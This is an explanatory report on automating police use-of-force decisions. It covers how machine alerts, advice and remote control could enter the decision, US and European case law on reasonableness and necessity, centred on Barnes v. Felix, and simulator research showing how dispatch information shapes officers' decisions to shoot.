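# Automated Force Decisions in Policing: What Use-of-Force Research Implies

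## What counts as police force and what it means to automate a force decision

Police use of force is physical coercion by officers to gain control of a person. It ranges from gripping an arm to using pepper spray or a Taser to firing a gun, and courts, legislatures and police departments set limits on it. Automating a force decision means giving a machine some part of the judgment behind it, from a small part, such as warning that someone is armed, to the whole choice to fire. Police already receive such warnings from software, and police in Dallas have killed a man with a remote-controlled robot. No police department is known to let a machine choose force by itself.

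An ordinary call illustrates what could be automated. Someone reports a man with a gun outside a convenience store. A dispatcher relays the report to an officer, who drives there and sees a man who fits the description, with his hands in his jacket pockets. The man pulls out a dark object. The officer has perhaps a second to identify it, judge what the man means to do with it and decide how to respond. Paul Taylor, a policing researcher at the University of Colorado Denver, put officers through a very similar simulated scene in which the object was a cell phone, the television station WRTV reported.

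### The steps of the decision

The encounter breaks into six steps. The officer receives information, perceives the scene, interprets what the person intends, chooses among options, acts, and then reassesses.

Police trainers already teach a similar process. The College of Policing's *Armed deployment* (2013), official guidance for armed officers in the UK, sets out a cycle of five phases: gather information, assess the threat, consider powers and policy, identify options, then act and review. The model in the Police Executive Research Forum's *ICAT Module #2* (2018), a lesson plan for American officers, is nearly the same. The six steps differ from both models by splitting threat assessment into perceiving and interpreting. This distinction matters for machines because a camera with good software might recognize objects well but be very bad at judging what a frightened man is about to do.

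A force decision starts with information, which is often poor. The College of Policing tells commanders to allow for reports that are wrong or based on assumptions. In November 2014 a Cleveland police officer answered a call about a Black male on a swing pointing a gun at people. Within seconds of arriving, the officer shot Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old who had been playing with an airsoft pistol.

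The typical mistake at the perceiving step is taking a phone for a gun. James, James and Vila (2016) call a shooting based on such a mistake of fact a threat-perception failure, whether or not the mistake was reasonable. Their other example is a furtive movement that an officer takes for a reach toward a weapon.

Interpreting is a separate problem, since an officer can identify an object correctly and still misjudge the danger. The College of Policing treats threat as the product of capability and intent. A gun in a man's hand establishes capability, but not whether he is about to fire, is putting the gun down, or carries it lawfully and doesn't know why someone is shouting at him. The College asks officers to consider his emotional state and whether he can understand what is happening. It also lets them rate the likelihood of harm as "unknown", which usually points to a gap in the intelligence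 that needs to be filled.

The officer then chooses among more options than shooting or not shooting. The College of Policing's list starts with waiting, which the College asks commanders to consider before any other option. It continues with keeping the person under observation, containing the area and talking to him, and ends with decisive action, meaning intercepting or challenging him. The officer outside the store could step back behind the car and call out, which takes a few seconds and keeps most of the other options open.

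Acting includes giving a warning as well as firing a shot. Reassessing means noticing that the facts have changed. If the man drops the object and raises his hands, the grounds for force are gone, and an officer who keeps using force has made a new and worse decision.

An officer cannot work through a six-part decision model in one second. The College of Policing acknowledges that officers in a fast-moving incident cannot always separate the phases or explain each one. The model is more useful for identifying where a decision went wrong and where a machine might be used.

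### Force, deadly force and de-escalation

American agencies disagree about where force begins. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Use of Force*, a federal reference page, defines it as the effort police require to gain compliance from an unwilling person. The Bureau's *Police Use of Nonfatal Force, 2002–11* (2015) relies on a survey that combined the threat and use of force, so shouting, cursing and pointing a gun counted alongside hitting and pepper spray. If the officer outside the store aims at the man, then sees the phone and lowers the gun, some agencies would record a use of force and others would record nothing. The same is true when a false software alert ends with officers pointing guns at someone who did nothing, so any count of the harm from alerts depends on the definition of force used.

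Deadly force is force likely to cause death or serious injury, mainly gunfire. The fullest American policy template is the *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2017, revised 2020), written jointly by eleven police leadership and labor organizations. It defines deadly force as any force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury. The Bureau of Justice Statistics definition depends instead on what the officer intended or knew. The risk-based definition is much easier to apply to a machine, because nobody has to determine what the machine knew.

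Less-lethal force, such as Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets, is meant to incapacitate without killing, though these weapons sometimes kill. The consensus policy defines less-lethal force as any physical effort to control a person that falls short of deadly force.

De-escalation means using time, distance, cover and communication to end an encounter with less force or none. According to the consensus policy, the purpose of de-escalation is to reduce the immediacy of the threat so that officers have more time, options and resources. Stepping behind the car and lowering one's voice are both examples.

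The Bureau of Justice Statistics distinguishes "use of excessive force," which is too much force in a single incident, from "excessive use of force," which is lawful force in too many incidents. A machine that made force easy and safe for police could lead to excessive use of force even if the force in each incident was not excessive. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organization, similarly warns that weaponized robots could be overused even where remote force would be constitutional.

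### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A false positive is a judgment that something is there when it isn't, as when the officer or the software mistakes the phone for a gun. A false negative is a failure to recognize something that is there, such as a real gun. The first error can kill the man outside the store, and the second can kill the officer or a bystander.

Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, unless the decision-maker also gets better information. Detection software typically gives each image a score, and a person sets the threshold above which it sends an alert. If the threshold is low, the software misses few guns but flags many phones. Officers make the same tradeoff through training and expectation, without a written threshold.

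The chance that an alert is correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among the people checked. In an invented example, software recognizes 99 of every 100 guns and wrongly flags 1 unarmed person in 1,000. It scans a million people, of whom 100 carry a visible gun. It flags 99 of those 100 and about 1,000 of the 999,900 who have no gun, so roughly one alert in eleven is right.

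Now give the same software 1,000 people of whom half are armed. It flags 495 armed people and, on average, less than one unarmed person, so nearly every alert is right. The general rule is:

share of alerts that are right = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The software was the same in both cases, so a police department cannot tell from a vendor's accuracy figure alone how often an alert will send officers to an unarmed person. This also matters for the officer, who arrives at a "man with a gun" call expecting a gun. That expectation is sensible if most such calls are accurate, but it is dangerous when a call is wrong.

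Some shootings of unarmed people are not false positives. Taylor (2019), in *Beyond false positives*, borrows psychologist James Reason's definition of error as a planned action that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. An officer who shoots a man, mistakenly believing he is armed, has made an error. If the officer knew the man was unarmed and shot him on purpose, the shooting was not an error, because the outcome matched the intention. A shooting out of criminal malice is a violation. To apply this scheme to a machine, someone has to write down beforehand what the system was supposed to do and for whom, so that there is an intention to compare with the result.

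### Five ways a machine can enter

Designers can automate some steps of a force decision without automating the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), a widely used model from human-factors engineering, divides the functions that designers can automate into acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. These functions match the steps of the force decision fairly well, and in policing they give five arrangements.

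| Arrangement | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Flags a possible weapon or threat | Everything after the warning |
| Advice | Recommends an option, such as waiting for backup | Accept or reject it, then act |
| Remote control | Carries a weapon or tool and uses it on command | Perceive through a camera, interpret, choose, give the command |
| Human confirmation | Selects a person, proposes force, applies it after approval | Approve or refuse |
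| Acting alone | Every step | Build it, deploy it, review what happened |

Some software already sends alerts, such as programs that scan school cameras for guns. In the store encounter, this software would stand in for the caller. Its alert comes from a machine's perceiving step, but the officer receives it as information, much like a dispatcher's message, and may have no way to tell how accurate it is. Camera drones also work at the information step, though they need not send alerts. Chula Vista, California, began flying them to emergency calls in 2018, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had completed a required step toward such programs, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). A drone overhead might show the officer that the dark object is a phone before anyone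 gets out of a car.

A system that gives advice goes beyond reporting a supposed fact and recommends an action. For example, it might advise an officer through an earpiece to hold back because a man seems confused. Police do not appear to receive live advice of this kind on whether to use force. But a gun alert also works as a recommendation where a department's practice is to send armed officers to every alert.

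Police have used force by remote control, but rarely. In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper during a standoff by detonating explosives on a robot, the first such killing by American police (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). In a milder case in 2026, Sacramento County deputies used a magnet attached to a drone to pull a knife from the hand of an apparently unconscious man (Bindman, *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*). In both cases people made the decision, from a safer place and with a narrower view of the scene.

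Human confirmation would mean, for example, that a drone picks out the man outside the store, classifies the object as a gun and fires a Taser only if an operator approves. No police department is known to use such a drone. The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of a proposed framework for regulating police robots, calls for a human in the loop wherever an algorithm assists a decision to send a robot somewhere, and for human control over how robots interact with people. It also notes that courts have probably not yet had occasion to define how much control is enough. This gap is serious because an operator who has two seconds to judge a box drawn around a "gun" may have little control over the decision.

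An autonomous force system is a machine that selects a person and applies force with no human decision in that instance. No police agency is publicly known to have one. The ACLU calls autonomous force "an entirely separate issue" from remote control and says the United States is "far from ready to contemplate" it.

Some robots patrol without supervision, but how independently a robot moves is a poor guide to who decides on force. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari point out in *Regulating Police Robots* that one robot may be under remote control for one task, navigate under supervision for another and patrol unsupervised for a third. A drone that flies itself to the store but fires only on an operator's command is under remote control for the purposes of force.

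### The standard and the machine

In the United States, an officer's use of force is judged by whether a reasonable officer facing the same facts would have used it. The consensus policy adds that officers should use force only when no reasonably effective alternative appears to exist. People disagree about how strict this standard is and how well courts apply it, but it provides a basis for judging an officer's decision. It is unclear whether a machine could meet the standard at the steps it takes over. Even software that tells phones from guns better than any officer would still have to assess intent, consider whether to wait, and respond when the man raises his hands.

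Another question is whether anyone would notice if the system failed. Even deaths, the hardest outcome to overlook, are often missing from the data on human officers. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two federal sources on killings by police from 2003 to 2011 and found that each had captured only about half the expected number. If a false alert leads police to put a man on his knees and then apologize, there may be no record of it, and a missed gun leaves no record unless someone later fires it. The Policing Project wants robots' commands recorded automatically in audit logs. This would help establish who ordered what, but a person would still have to find out whether an object flagged as a gun was a phone.

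## How courts judge whether force was reasonable

American courts judge most police force under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Stopping a person by force is a seizure, so the legal question is whether the force was reasonable. Someone who thinks it was unreasonable can sue the officer for damages under Section 1983, a federal law covering violations of constitutional rights by state and local officials. Most American law on police force comes from these civil suits. Criminal charges against officers usually rest on state law, which can be stricter.

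### The constitutional test

The Supreme Court limited when police may shoot people who run away in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). In 1974 a Memphis officer, Elton Hymon, answered a burglary call and saw fifteen-year-old Edward Garner at a fence behind the house. Hymon shone a flashlight on him and was fairly sure he had no weapon. He called "police, halt", and when Garner started over the fence, Hymon shot him in the head. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. Tennessee law at the time let police use whatever force they needed to arrest a fleeing felon.

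In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), the Supreme Court held that an officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause (a solid factual basis) to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. Where feasible, the officer must give a warning first. Suspicion of burglary alone did not justify shooting Edward Garner, the suspect in the case.

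*Graham v. Connor* (1989) began at a convenience store in Charlotte, North Carolina. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went in for orange juice, but he saw a long line and hurried out. An officer named Connor thought this was suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham, dismissed the explanation about his diabetes and left him with a broken foot. Connor then learned that nothing had happened at the store.

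In Graham v. Connor, the Supreme Court set one test for all force during stops and arrests. It named three factors: how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person is resisting arrest or trying to flee. Courts judge the force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for the split-second judgments officers often have to make.

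The test is objective, so neither hatred of the suspect nor good intentions affect whether an officer's force was reasonable. Courts consider the facts the officer knew at the time. If the man outside the store pulls out a phone and the officer shoots him, a court will consider whether a reasonable officer, with the same dispatch report and the same view of his hands, would have taken the phone for a gun. A threat-perception failure is lawful if it was reasonable. *5th Circ. Backs Texas Cop In Mistaken-Identity Shooting Suit* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a man whom police had shot in a case of mistaken identity, finding that the officer had not violated his rights.

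Courts have no formula for weighing these factors. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan repeated an earlier statement that there is no "easy-to-apply legal test" for force. She added that an officer's warnings and other attempts to control the encounter can also matter. Two judges can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the force was reasonable. In *Barnes*, the appeals judge who wrote the opinion for the officer also wrote separately that he would have found the force excessive if precedent had let him consider all the circumstances.

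### The toll stop

On April 28, 2016, Roberto Felix, a traffic enforcement officer near Houston, heard a radio alert about a Toyota with unpaid tolls and pulled the car over. The driver, 24-year-old Ashtian Barnes, said he did not have his license and that the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. According to his mother's lawyers, Fomby and Fomby (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, another driver had run up the tolls. Barnes searched through some papers, and Felix told him several times to stop digging around and said he smelled marijuana.

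A dashboard camera recorded what followed. At about 2:45:43 p.m. Felix asked Barnes to get out, and the door opened while Felix's hand was on his holster. Five seconds later the taillights came on. About a second later Felix drew his gun and the car started to move. He stepped onto the doorsill and shouted twice at Barnes not to move. His head was above the roof, so he could not see inside. At 2:45:52, about two seconds after stepping onto the sill, he fired the first of two shots. Barnes stopped the car and died at the scene. Investigators later found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat, but Felix had not known about it, so it could not help justify the shots.

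Barnes's mother, Janice Barnes, sued. The trial judge ruled for Felix under the moment-of-threat rule, which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied to deadly force. Under this rule, a judge considered only whether the officer was in danger at the moment of the threat that led him to shoot. For Felix, that was the two seconds he spent on the doorsill, and the judge could not consider why he was there. An officer clinging to a moving car can reasonably fear for his life, which was enough for Felix to win.

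Judge Patrick Higginbotham, writing for the appeals panel in 2024, applied the rule because precedent bound him to. He then wrote a concurrence to his own opinion, in which he criticized the rule and said that under the totality of the circumstances he would have found that Felix violated Barnes's rights. A law student's or scholar's reader can follow his reasons in

According to Milburn's *Looking Beyond the Moment of Threat*, unpaid tolls gave Felix no reason to suspect danger, and Barnes had decided to leave before Felix jumped onto the car.

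All nine justices rejected the moment-of-threat rule in May 2025. Kagan reasoned that *Garner* and *Graham* require courts to consider the totality of the circumstances, which a judge cannot do while wearing "chronological blinders". The moment of the shot will often matter most, because the court is reviewing the officer's choice at that moment. But earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand that moment, including whether an ambiguous movement looks threatening.

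Considering what happened before police used force can help either side. Kagan's main example was *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which police shot a driver whose car had come nearly to a standstill. That moment alone might not have justified the shots, but the driver had just led police on a chase of more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, and was still trying to get away. The Court found the shooting reasonable partly because of the chase.

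Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the opinion and wrote separately, for himself and three colleagues, about drivers who pull away from a stop. He concluded that the officer has no particularly good or safe option. Letting the driver go may leave a dangerous person at large and encourage others to flee, and police may not find the driver later through the license plate. Chases are often deadly, and Kavanaugh cited a count of more than 500 bystander deaths from 2017 through 2022. Shooting at the tires often fails, and jumping onto the car can kill the officer. Nahmod suggests in *Supreme Court Adopts “Totality of Circumstances” Approach* that Kavanaugh may have been signaling to judges how such cases should come out.

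### The same judge, a different answer

The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in September 2025 the same panel ruled for Felix again. Higginbotham (2025), in *Barnes v. Felix*, now considered the whole stop and found that Felix faced only bad options. If he stayed on the pavement, Barnes might start a high-speed chase in rush-hour traffic or hit him with the car. On the doorsill he could at least hold on and order Barnes to stop. The panel held that neither the jump nor the shots were unreasonable. The video and testimony had not changed since 2024, but Higginbotham relied heavily on Kavanaugh's new concurrence.

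The weakest part of the opinion is its use of *Plumhoff*. The Supreme Court had concluded that the driver in that case was "intent on resuming" his flight and would "again" endanger others. Higginbotham replaced "resuming" and "again" with ellipses when he quoted the passage, and applied it to Barnes, whose car had been moving for about three seconds when Felix fired. The driver in *Plumhoff* had just driven through traffic at 100 miles an hour, so there was reason to expect that he would endanger others again if he got away, whereas Barnes had shown only that he wanted to leave.

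Fomby and Fomby argued that the panel had in effect allowed deadly force against any motorist who poses a "risk of flight". That overstates the ruling, since the panel also relied on the danger to Felix on the accelerating car. Milburn argues more narrowly that if every option is bad once a suspect flees, a court has no way to call any of them unreasonable. Janice Barnes's lawyers objected that the panel decided the question without full briefs or argument, after all the parties had told it that it was not well placed to do so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Barnes Family* that a jury should have decided whether Felix acted reasonably.

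No Fifth Circuit judge asked for a vote on rehearing the case before the full court (order in Fomby and Fomby, *Supplemental Appendix*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal in April 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). Declining a case sets no precedent, so the justices have not endorsed the panel's reasoning.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. In *Barnes v. Felix*, Justice Kagan left the question open because the lower courts had never considered it. Felix's lawyers had argued that an officer does not lose the right to defend himself because of an earlier mistake. The Constitutional Accountability Center objects to shielding officers who use deadly force in crises they created.

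Appeals courts differ on whether to consider an officer's role in creating the need for deadly force. In the Tenth Circuit, judges consider whether the officer's reckless conduct created that need. Milburn counts only the Ninth and Tenth Circuits as having such a rule, although Higginbotham also quotes a Sixth Circuit opinion under which deadly force may be excessive if the officer unreasonably put himself in danger. Milburn proposes limiting Kavanaugh's reasoning so that courts would accept an officer's choice among bad options unless it was reckless. Under that rule, the case against Felix would depend on whether his jump was reckless.

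### How other courts have applied *Barnes*

The Fourth Circuit, which had also used a moment-of-threat rule, applied the wider test in April 2026 and ruled against an officer. *Margaret Byers v. Gordon Painter* (Keenan, 2026) describes the death of Charles Byers, a Virginia man with schizoaffective disorder. A magistrate had ordered him detained for treatment, but a jail released him, and he walked about fourteen miles toward his parents' neighborhood. Residents reported attempted break-ins. Two officers found him barefoot, with a hatchet at his side.

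Byers ignored orders to drop the hatchet, and a Taser did not stop him. He told the officers to "come get it" while backing away. He was about 25 feet away and looking over his shoulder when Officer Gordon Painter fired three shots. Byers then ran, and Painter fired three or four more, hitting him in the back. Painter argued that the hatchet, Byers's refusal to drop it and the earlier break-in attempts made him an immediate threat. The court disagreed, two to one. It was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and at that stage judges accept the family's account unless the video plainly contradicts it.

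The trial judge in Byers's case had looked only at the final moments and had also ruled against Painter, so the wider view did not change the result there or in *Barnes*. Two appeals are too few to show how often the new test matters, but they give no sign of a sudden shift toward plaintiffs or officers. The Supreme Court also sent an Eighth Circuit case back for reconsideration under *Barnes*. In that case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), a trial judge had denied immunity to an officer who fired a launcher at a man named Marks, finding no significant threat of death or serious harm, and the Eighth Circuit had affirmed.

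Judges still disagree about when force against fleeing suspects is reasonable. In December 2025, the Fifth Circuit (2025) revived a suit against Jonathan Granado, a Texas officer who had shot and killed a man running from police. Two months later, the full court refused to rehear the case, and five judges joined a dissent (Fifth Circuit, 2026). In Minnesota, lower courts found that a state trooper reasonably used deadly force against Ricky Cobb, who tried to drive off while another trooper was leaning into his car. The Supreme Court let that result stand in November 2026 (Police1, *Supreme Court declines to hear appeal, ending lawsuit against Minn. troopers*, 2026).

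Courts can also judge shots separately. In June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that a jury could decide whether the last two shots by a Los Angeles officer, Toni McBride, were excessive (Police1, *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer*, 2026). An officer may have good grounds for the first shot but not the last, and so has a duty to keep reassessing while using force. Reassessing is hard because a person can fall or drop a weapon in less time than an officer needs to stop firing.

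Under the wider test, investigators also need to know what happened before the officer drew a gun, so a recording that starts at that point is no longer enough. The Michigan State Police reminded officers in *Legal Update No. 164* (2025) that plaintiffs can now use the totality of the circumstances to criticize the decisions that led up to force. Expert witnesses may have to say whether the officer had reasonable alternatives, according to *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), a summary for forensic psychiatrists.

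### Qualified immunity

A plaintiff who proves that force was excessive can still lose, because qualified immunity protects an officer from paying damages unless the officer violated a constitutional right and the law at the time clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. In force cases, "clearly established" usually means that an earlier decision on closely similar facts had put the question beyond debate. Courts justify the doctrine as giving officers room for reasonable mistakes. In a phrase Higginbotham quotes, it protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law."

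In *Mullenix v. Luna* (2015), for example, a Texas trooper fired from an overpass at a fleeing car, hoping to disable it, and killed the driver. Other officers had already laid spike strips on the road below. The Supreme Court granted the trooper immunity because no earlier decision had clearly prohibited such a shot, and it did not decide whether the shot was constitutional. Courts may skip that question whenever they find that the law was unclear. Each time they do, the next plaintiff with similar facts still has no precedent to cite, which would be a serious difficulty for anyone injured by a new kind of weapon.

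The panel ruled for Felix because it found no violation, so it never considered whether the law was clearly established. The burden of proof for immunity also varies by circuit. In the Fifth Circuit the plaintiff must overcome the defense, while in the Fourth the officer must establish it.

Nahmod answers the worry that the wider *Barnes* test puts officers at undue risk by pointing out that they still have qualified immunity, which plaintiffs often find hard to overcome. That immunity disadvantages people harmed by police mistakes. According to a lawsuit described in Civil Rights Corps' *Fifth Circuit Reinstates Claims Against Harris County Deputy Constables* (2026), deputies in Texas entered the wrong house at night and held a man, Tyler Harrington, at gunpoint after wondering aloud whether they had the right address. The court let his claims over the entry proceed but dismissed his excessive-force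 claim on immunity grounds.

Qualified immunity can also protect an officer who acts on someone else's false information. In 2019 Houston police raided the home of Dennis Tuttle and Rhogena Nicholas on a warrant that another officer had obtained by lying about a drug purchase. Both residents died in the gunfire. The opinion by Clement (2026) decided the suit against Felipe Gallegos, the officer who fired the fatal shots, on qualified immunity. *Houston officer who fired fatal shots in no-knock warrant case* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Gallegos received immunity because he reasonably believed he was carrying out a lawful search warrant. An officer who relies on a false software alert could make a similar argument.

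Cities and counties cannot claim qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. A dismissed lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the force was proper, and a researcher who used court outcomes to label force decisions as good or bad would mislabel some of them.

### The necessity standard

Outside the United States, the usual question about deadly force is whether it was necessary. The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) are not a binding treaty, but courts and governments often refer to them. Under the principles, officers should try nonviolent means first. They may use firearms against people only when facing grave danger, mainly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable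 to protect life. Officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless doing so would be dangerous or plainly pointless. Afterward they must get medical help to the injured and report what happened.

Europe's binding rule is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits lethal force only where it is "absolutely necessary" for purposes such as defending people from violence. The leading case, *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar in March 1988. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. None of the three was armed or carrying a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

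The European Court of Human Rights did not fault the soldiers for firing, because they honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives. Such a belief can justify force even if it turns out to be mistaken. The court also examined the operation and found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and they had presented guesses to the soldiers as certainties. The soldiers were trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead, so these errors were very likely to lead to deaths.

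If dispatchers or software report that a man certainly has a gun, the officer's mistake may be reasonable even though the system that produced it is at fault. *McCann* covers this kind of failure, which an American suit against the shooter often misses. In the United States, a plaintiff would generally have to sue the city and prove a bad policy or custom.

British police guidance applies the same ideas before anyone fires. The College of Policing tells officers to use force only when other methods have failed or have no realistic prospect of success, and to plan operations to minimize the use of lethal force. Its advice to commanders on waiting and on unreliable reports serves the same purpose.

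Some American states have moved toward requiring by law that force be necessary. California did so in 2019, a year after Sacramento police shot and killed Stephon Clark after mistaking his cell phone for a gun. Under the California law, officers may use deadly force only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to catch a fleeing person whose felony caused or threatened such harm and who will cause more unless caught immediately. A threat is imminent only if the person has the present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to cause the harm immediately, so even a strong fear of future harm is not enough. Officers may not use deadly force on people who are a danger only to themselves.

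The California law also partly answers the question that the justices left open in *Barnes*, because it includes the officer's own conduct before the shooting in the totality of the circumstances. It does not specify how much that conduct should count. It also does not define "necessary," because legislators removed a definition from the bill during negotiations with police groups. Under Washington State's 2021 law, force is necessary when no reasonably effective alternative exists and the response is proportional to the threat.

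The standards differ less than their wording suggests. All of them excuse some reasonable mistakes, and *Garner* already includes a necessity condition for fleeing suspects. They differ most in how much it matters whether the officer had a safer option. Under *Graham*, an officer who had one may still have acted reasonably, but under a necessity standard it can decide the case.

### A checklist of legal requirements

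The table lists what a decision-maker, human or automated, must perceive, weigh and do under each test. It leaves out qualified immunity because that determines who pays damages, not whether the force was lawful.

| Test | Perceive | Weigh | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garner*: deadly force against a fleeing person | Whether the person is armed, or has caused or threatened serious injury | The danger to others if the person escapes; whether lesser force would prevent the escape | Warn first where feasible; hold fire if the person is not dangerous enough |
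| *Graham* and *Barnes*: all force in stops and arrests | The suspected crime, any immediate threat, resistance or flight, and the earlier events that explain them | The person's interests against the government's, as a reasonable officer on the scene would | Keep force in proportion; reassess between shots; stop when the threat ends |
| UN Basic Principles | An imminent threat of death or serious injury | Whether less extreme means would be enough | Try nonviolent means; identify oneself and warn; get medical help; report the incident |
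| Article 2 and *McCann* | The threat, and signs that the intelligence is wrong | Whether lethal force is absolutely necessary | Plan the operation to avoid lethal force; pass on uncertainty along with the information |
| California's 2019 law | Present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to cause death or serious injury | Whether deadly force is necessary, given the officer's own conduct as well as the suspect's | Identify oneself and warn where feasible; never use deadly force on someone who endangers only himself |

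## Simulator and laboratory experiments on officers' decisions to shoot

Under *Graham*, an officer who mistakes a phone for a gun and shoots has acted lawfully if a reasonable officer could have made the same mistake. A judge has to estimate whether that is so from a single case, but researchers can show hundreds of officers the same scene, change one detail and count how many shoot.

### A false word from the dispatcher

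Paul Taylor's simulated scene with the cell phone came from a simulator experiment with 306 active officers, which he reported in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). Each officer carried a laser gun in a firearms simulator, heard a recorded call about a possible trespass in progress, and then faced a man on a big screen who fit the description. The man quickly pulled an object from his pocket, which was a gun in some videos and a phone in others.

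The calls differed by one update. In the control group, which heard only the original report, 28% of officers shot the man when he produced a phone, according to the university's account, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020). The figure was 62% among officers who heard that he "appeared to be holding a gun" and 6% among those who heard that he appeared to be talking on a cellphone.

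Officers were randomly assigned to calls, so the call itself caused the differences. Compared with the control group, one false sentence more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings, and one accurate sentence cut it by almost four fifths. The control group's rate is also troubling, because nobody had mentioned a weapon to those officers. Taylor argues that the reassuring update should have made little difference if officers always erred on the side of their own safety. He thinks they were trying to avoid a mistake and relied on what they had heard.

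The officers did not seem to know that the dispatch information had influenced them. When Taylor asked them afterward why they had or hadn't fired, they often pointed to the motion of the man's hand, and none mentioned the dispatch information, he said in the Inlander's *Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*. Tactical Science's *Decision Making Under Fire* summarizes another simulator study in which officers did list information from dispatch or bystanders among the things that shaped their decisions. Still, an officer's sincere account of why he fired can leave out the main cause, which is a problem for courts and investigators who depend on such accounts.

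Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, estimated from a Guardian newspaper database that dispatch had told officers whether the person was armed in 55% of real police shootings. The director of one dispatch center told them that callers sometimes invent a weapon to get a faster response. A call can also prime officers without mentioning a weapon. Gillooly (2019) gives the example of Henry Louis Gates Jr., the Harvard professor whom police arrested in 2009 after a caller reported a possible break-in. Gates had been trying to unjam his own front door.

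### How a call changes what a glimpse means

Taylor attributes his result to confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a first interpretation and overlook evidence against it. But a small calculation shows that a false call would lead even officers who reasoned perfectly to shoot some people by mistake.

Suppose an officer catches a glimpse of a dark object, and that such a glimpse is twice as likely if the object is a gun as if it is a phone. How sure should he be that it is a gun? The answer depends on what he believed beforehand:

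odds after the glimpse = odds before the glimpse × 2

If an officer starts with a 10% chance that the person has a gun, the odds are 1 to 9. The glimpse doubles them to 2 to 9, or 18%. An officer who has just heard "he's holding a gun", and who knows that about half of such reports are true, starts at even odds, and the same glimpse raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. If both officers fire only when they think a gun is more likely than not, the second shoots and the first waits. To become as sure as the second, the first would need a glimpse eighteen times as likely with a gun as without one.

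Neither officer has reasoned badly, but confirmation bias would be a mistake in reasoning. An officer who expects a gun might treat the glimpse as four times as likely with a gun when it is only twice as likely, and he would then be 80% sure instead of 67%. Researchers cannot tell from Taylor's percentages whether officers made this mistake or reasoned soundly from a bad tip, because both lead to more shootings. To tell them apart, they also need to know how long each decision took.

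### Evidence that builds up over time

Psychologists often analyze fast choices between two options with the diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running tally of evidence that moves between two boundaries, here "shoot" and "don't shoot". The tally wobbles, because each moment's evidence is noisy, and the person acts when it reaches a boundary. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- The start point, β, is the tally's position before any evidence arrives, as a fraction of the distance between the boundaries. A value above 0.5 means a prior leaning toward shooting.
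- The drift rate, δ, is the average direction and strength of the evidence. It is positive if the evidence points to shooting and negative if it points the other way.
- The threshold, α, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person sets it higher, which makes decisions slower and more accurate.
- Nondecision time, τ, covers everything else, such as moving a finger.

With the noise scaled to 1, the chance of shooting is

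P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2δβα)) / (1 − e^(−2δα))

The model separates the two explanations of Taylor's result. If a tip only raises the officer's initial expectation, it should move the start point toward "shoot". If it also changes how the officer interprets the object, it should change the drift rate as well.

Johnson and colleagues tested students and police officers on a computer task. A message such as "The suspect is an armed Black male" appeared for two seconds, and then a man appeared in a street or park with a handgun or something harmless. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". The messages always gave the man's race correctly, but he was armed in only 75% of the cases where they said he was. Participants knew that the messages were sometimes wrong.

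The largest officer sample was 100 officers from one Midwestern department. Those who received messages wrongly shot 13.3% of unarmed men when the message did not mention a weapon and 21.7% when it falsely did. When the message correctly mentioned a weapon, the share of armed men they failed to shoot fell from 25% to 14.5%. Messages that did not mention a weapon were not quite a no-information baseline, because only a quarter of the men in those cases were armed and officers may have picked up on that.

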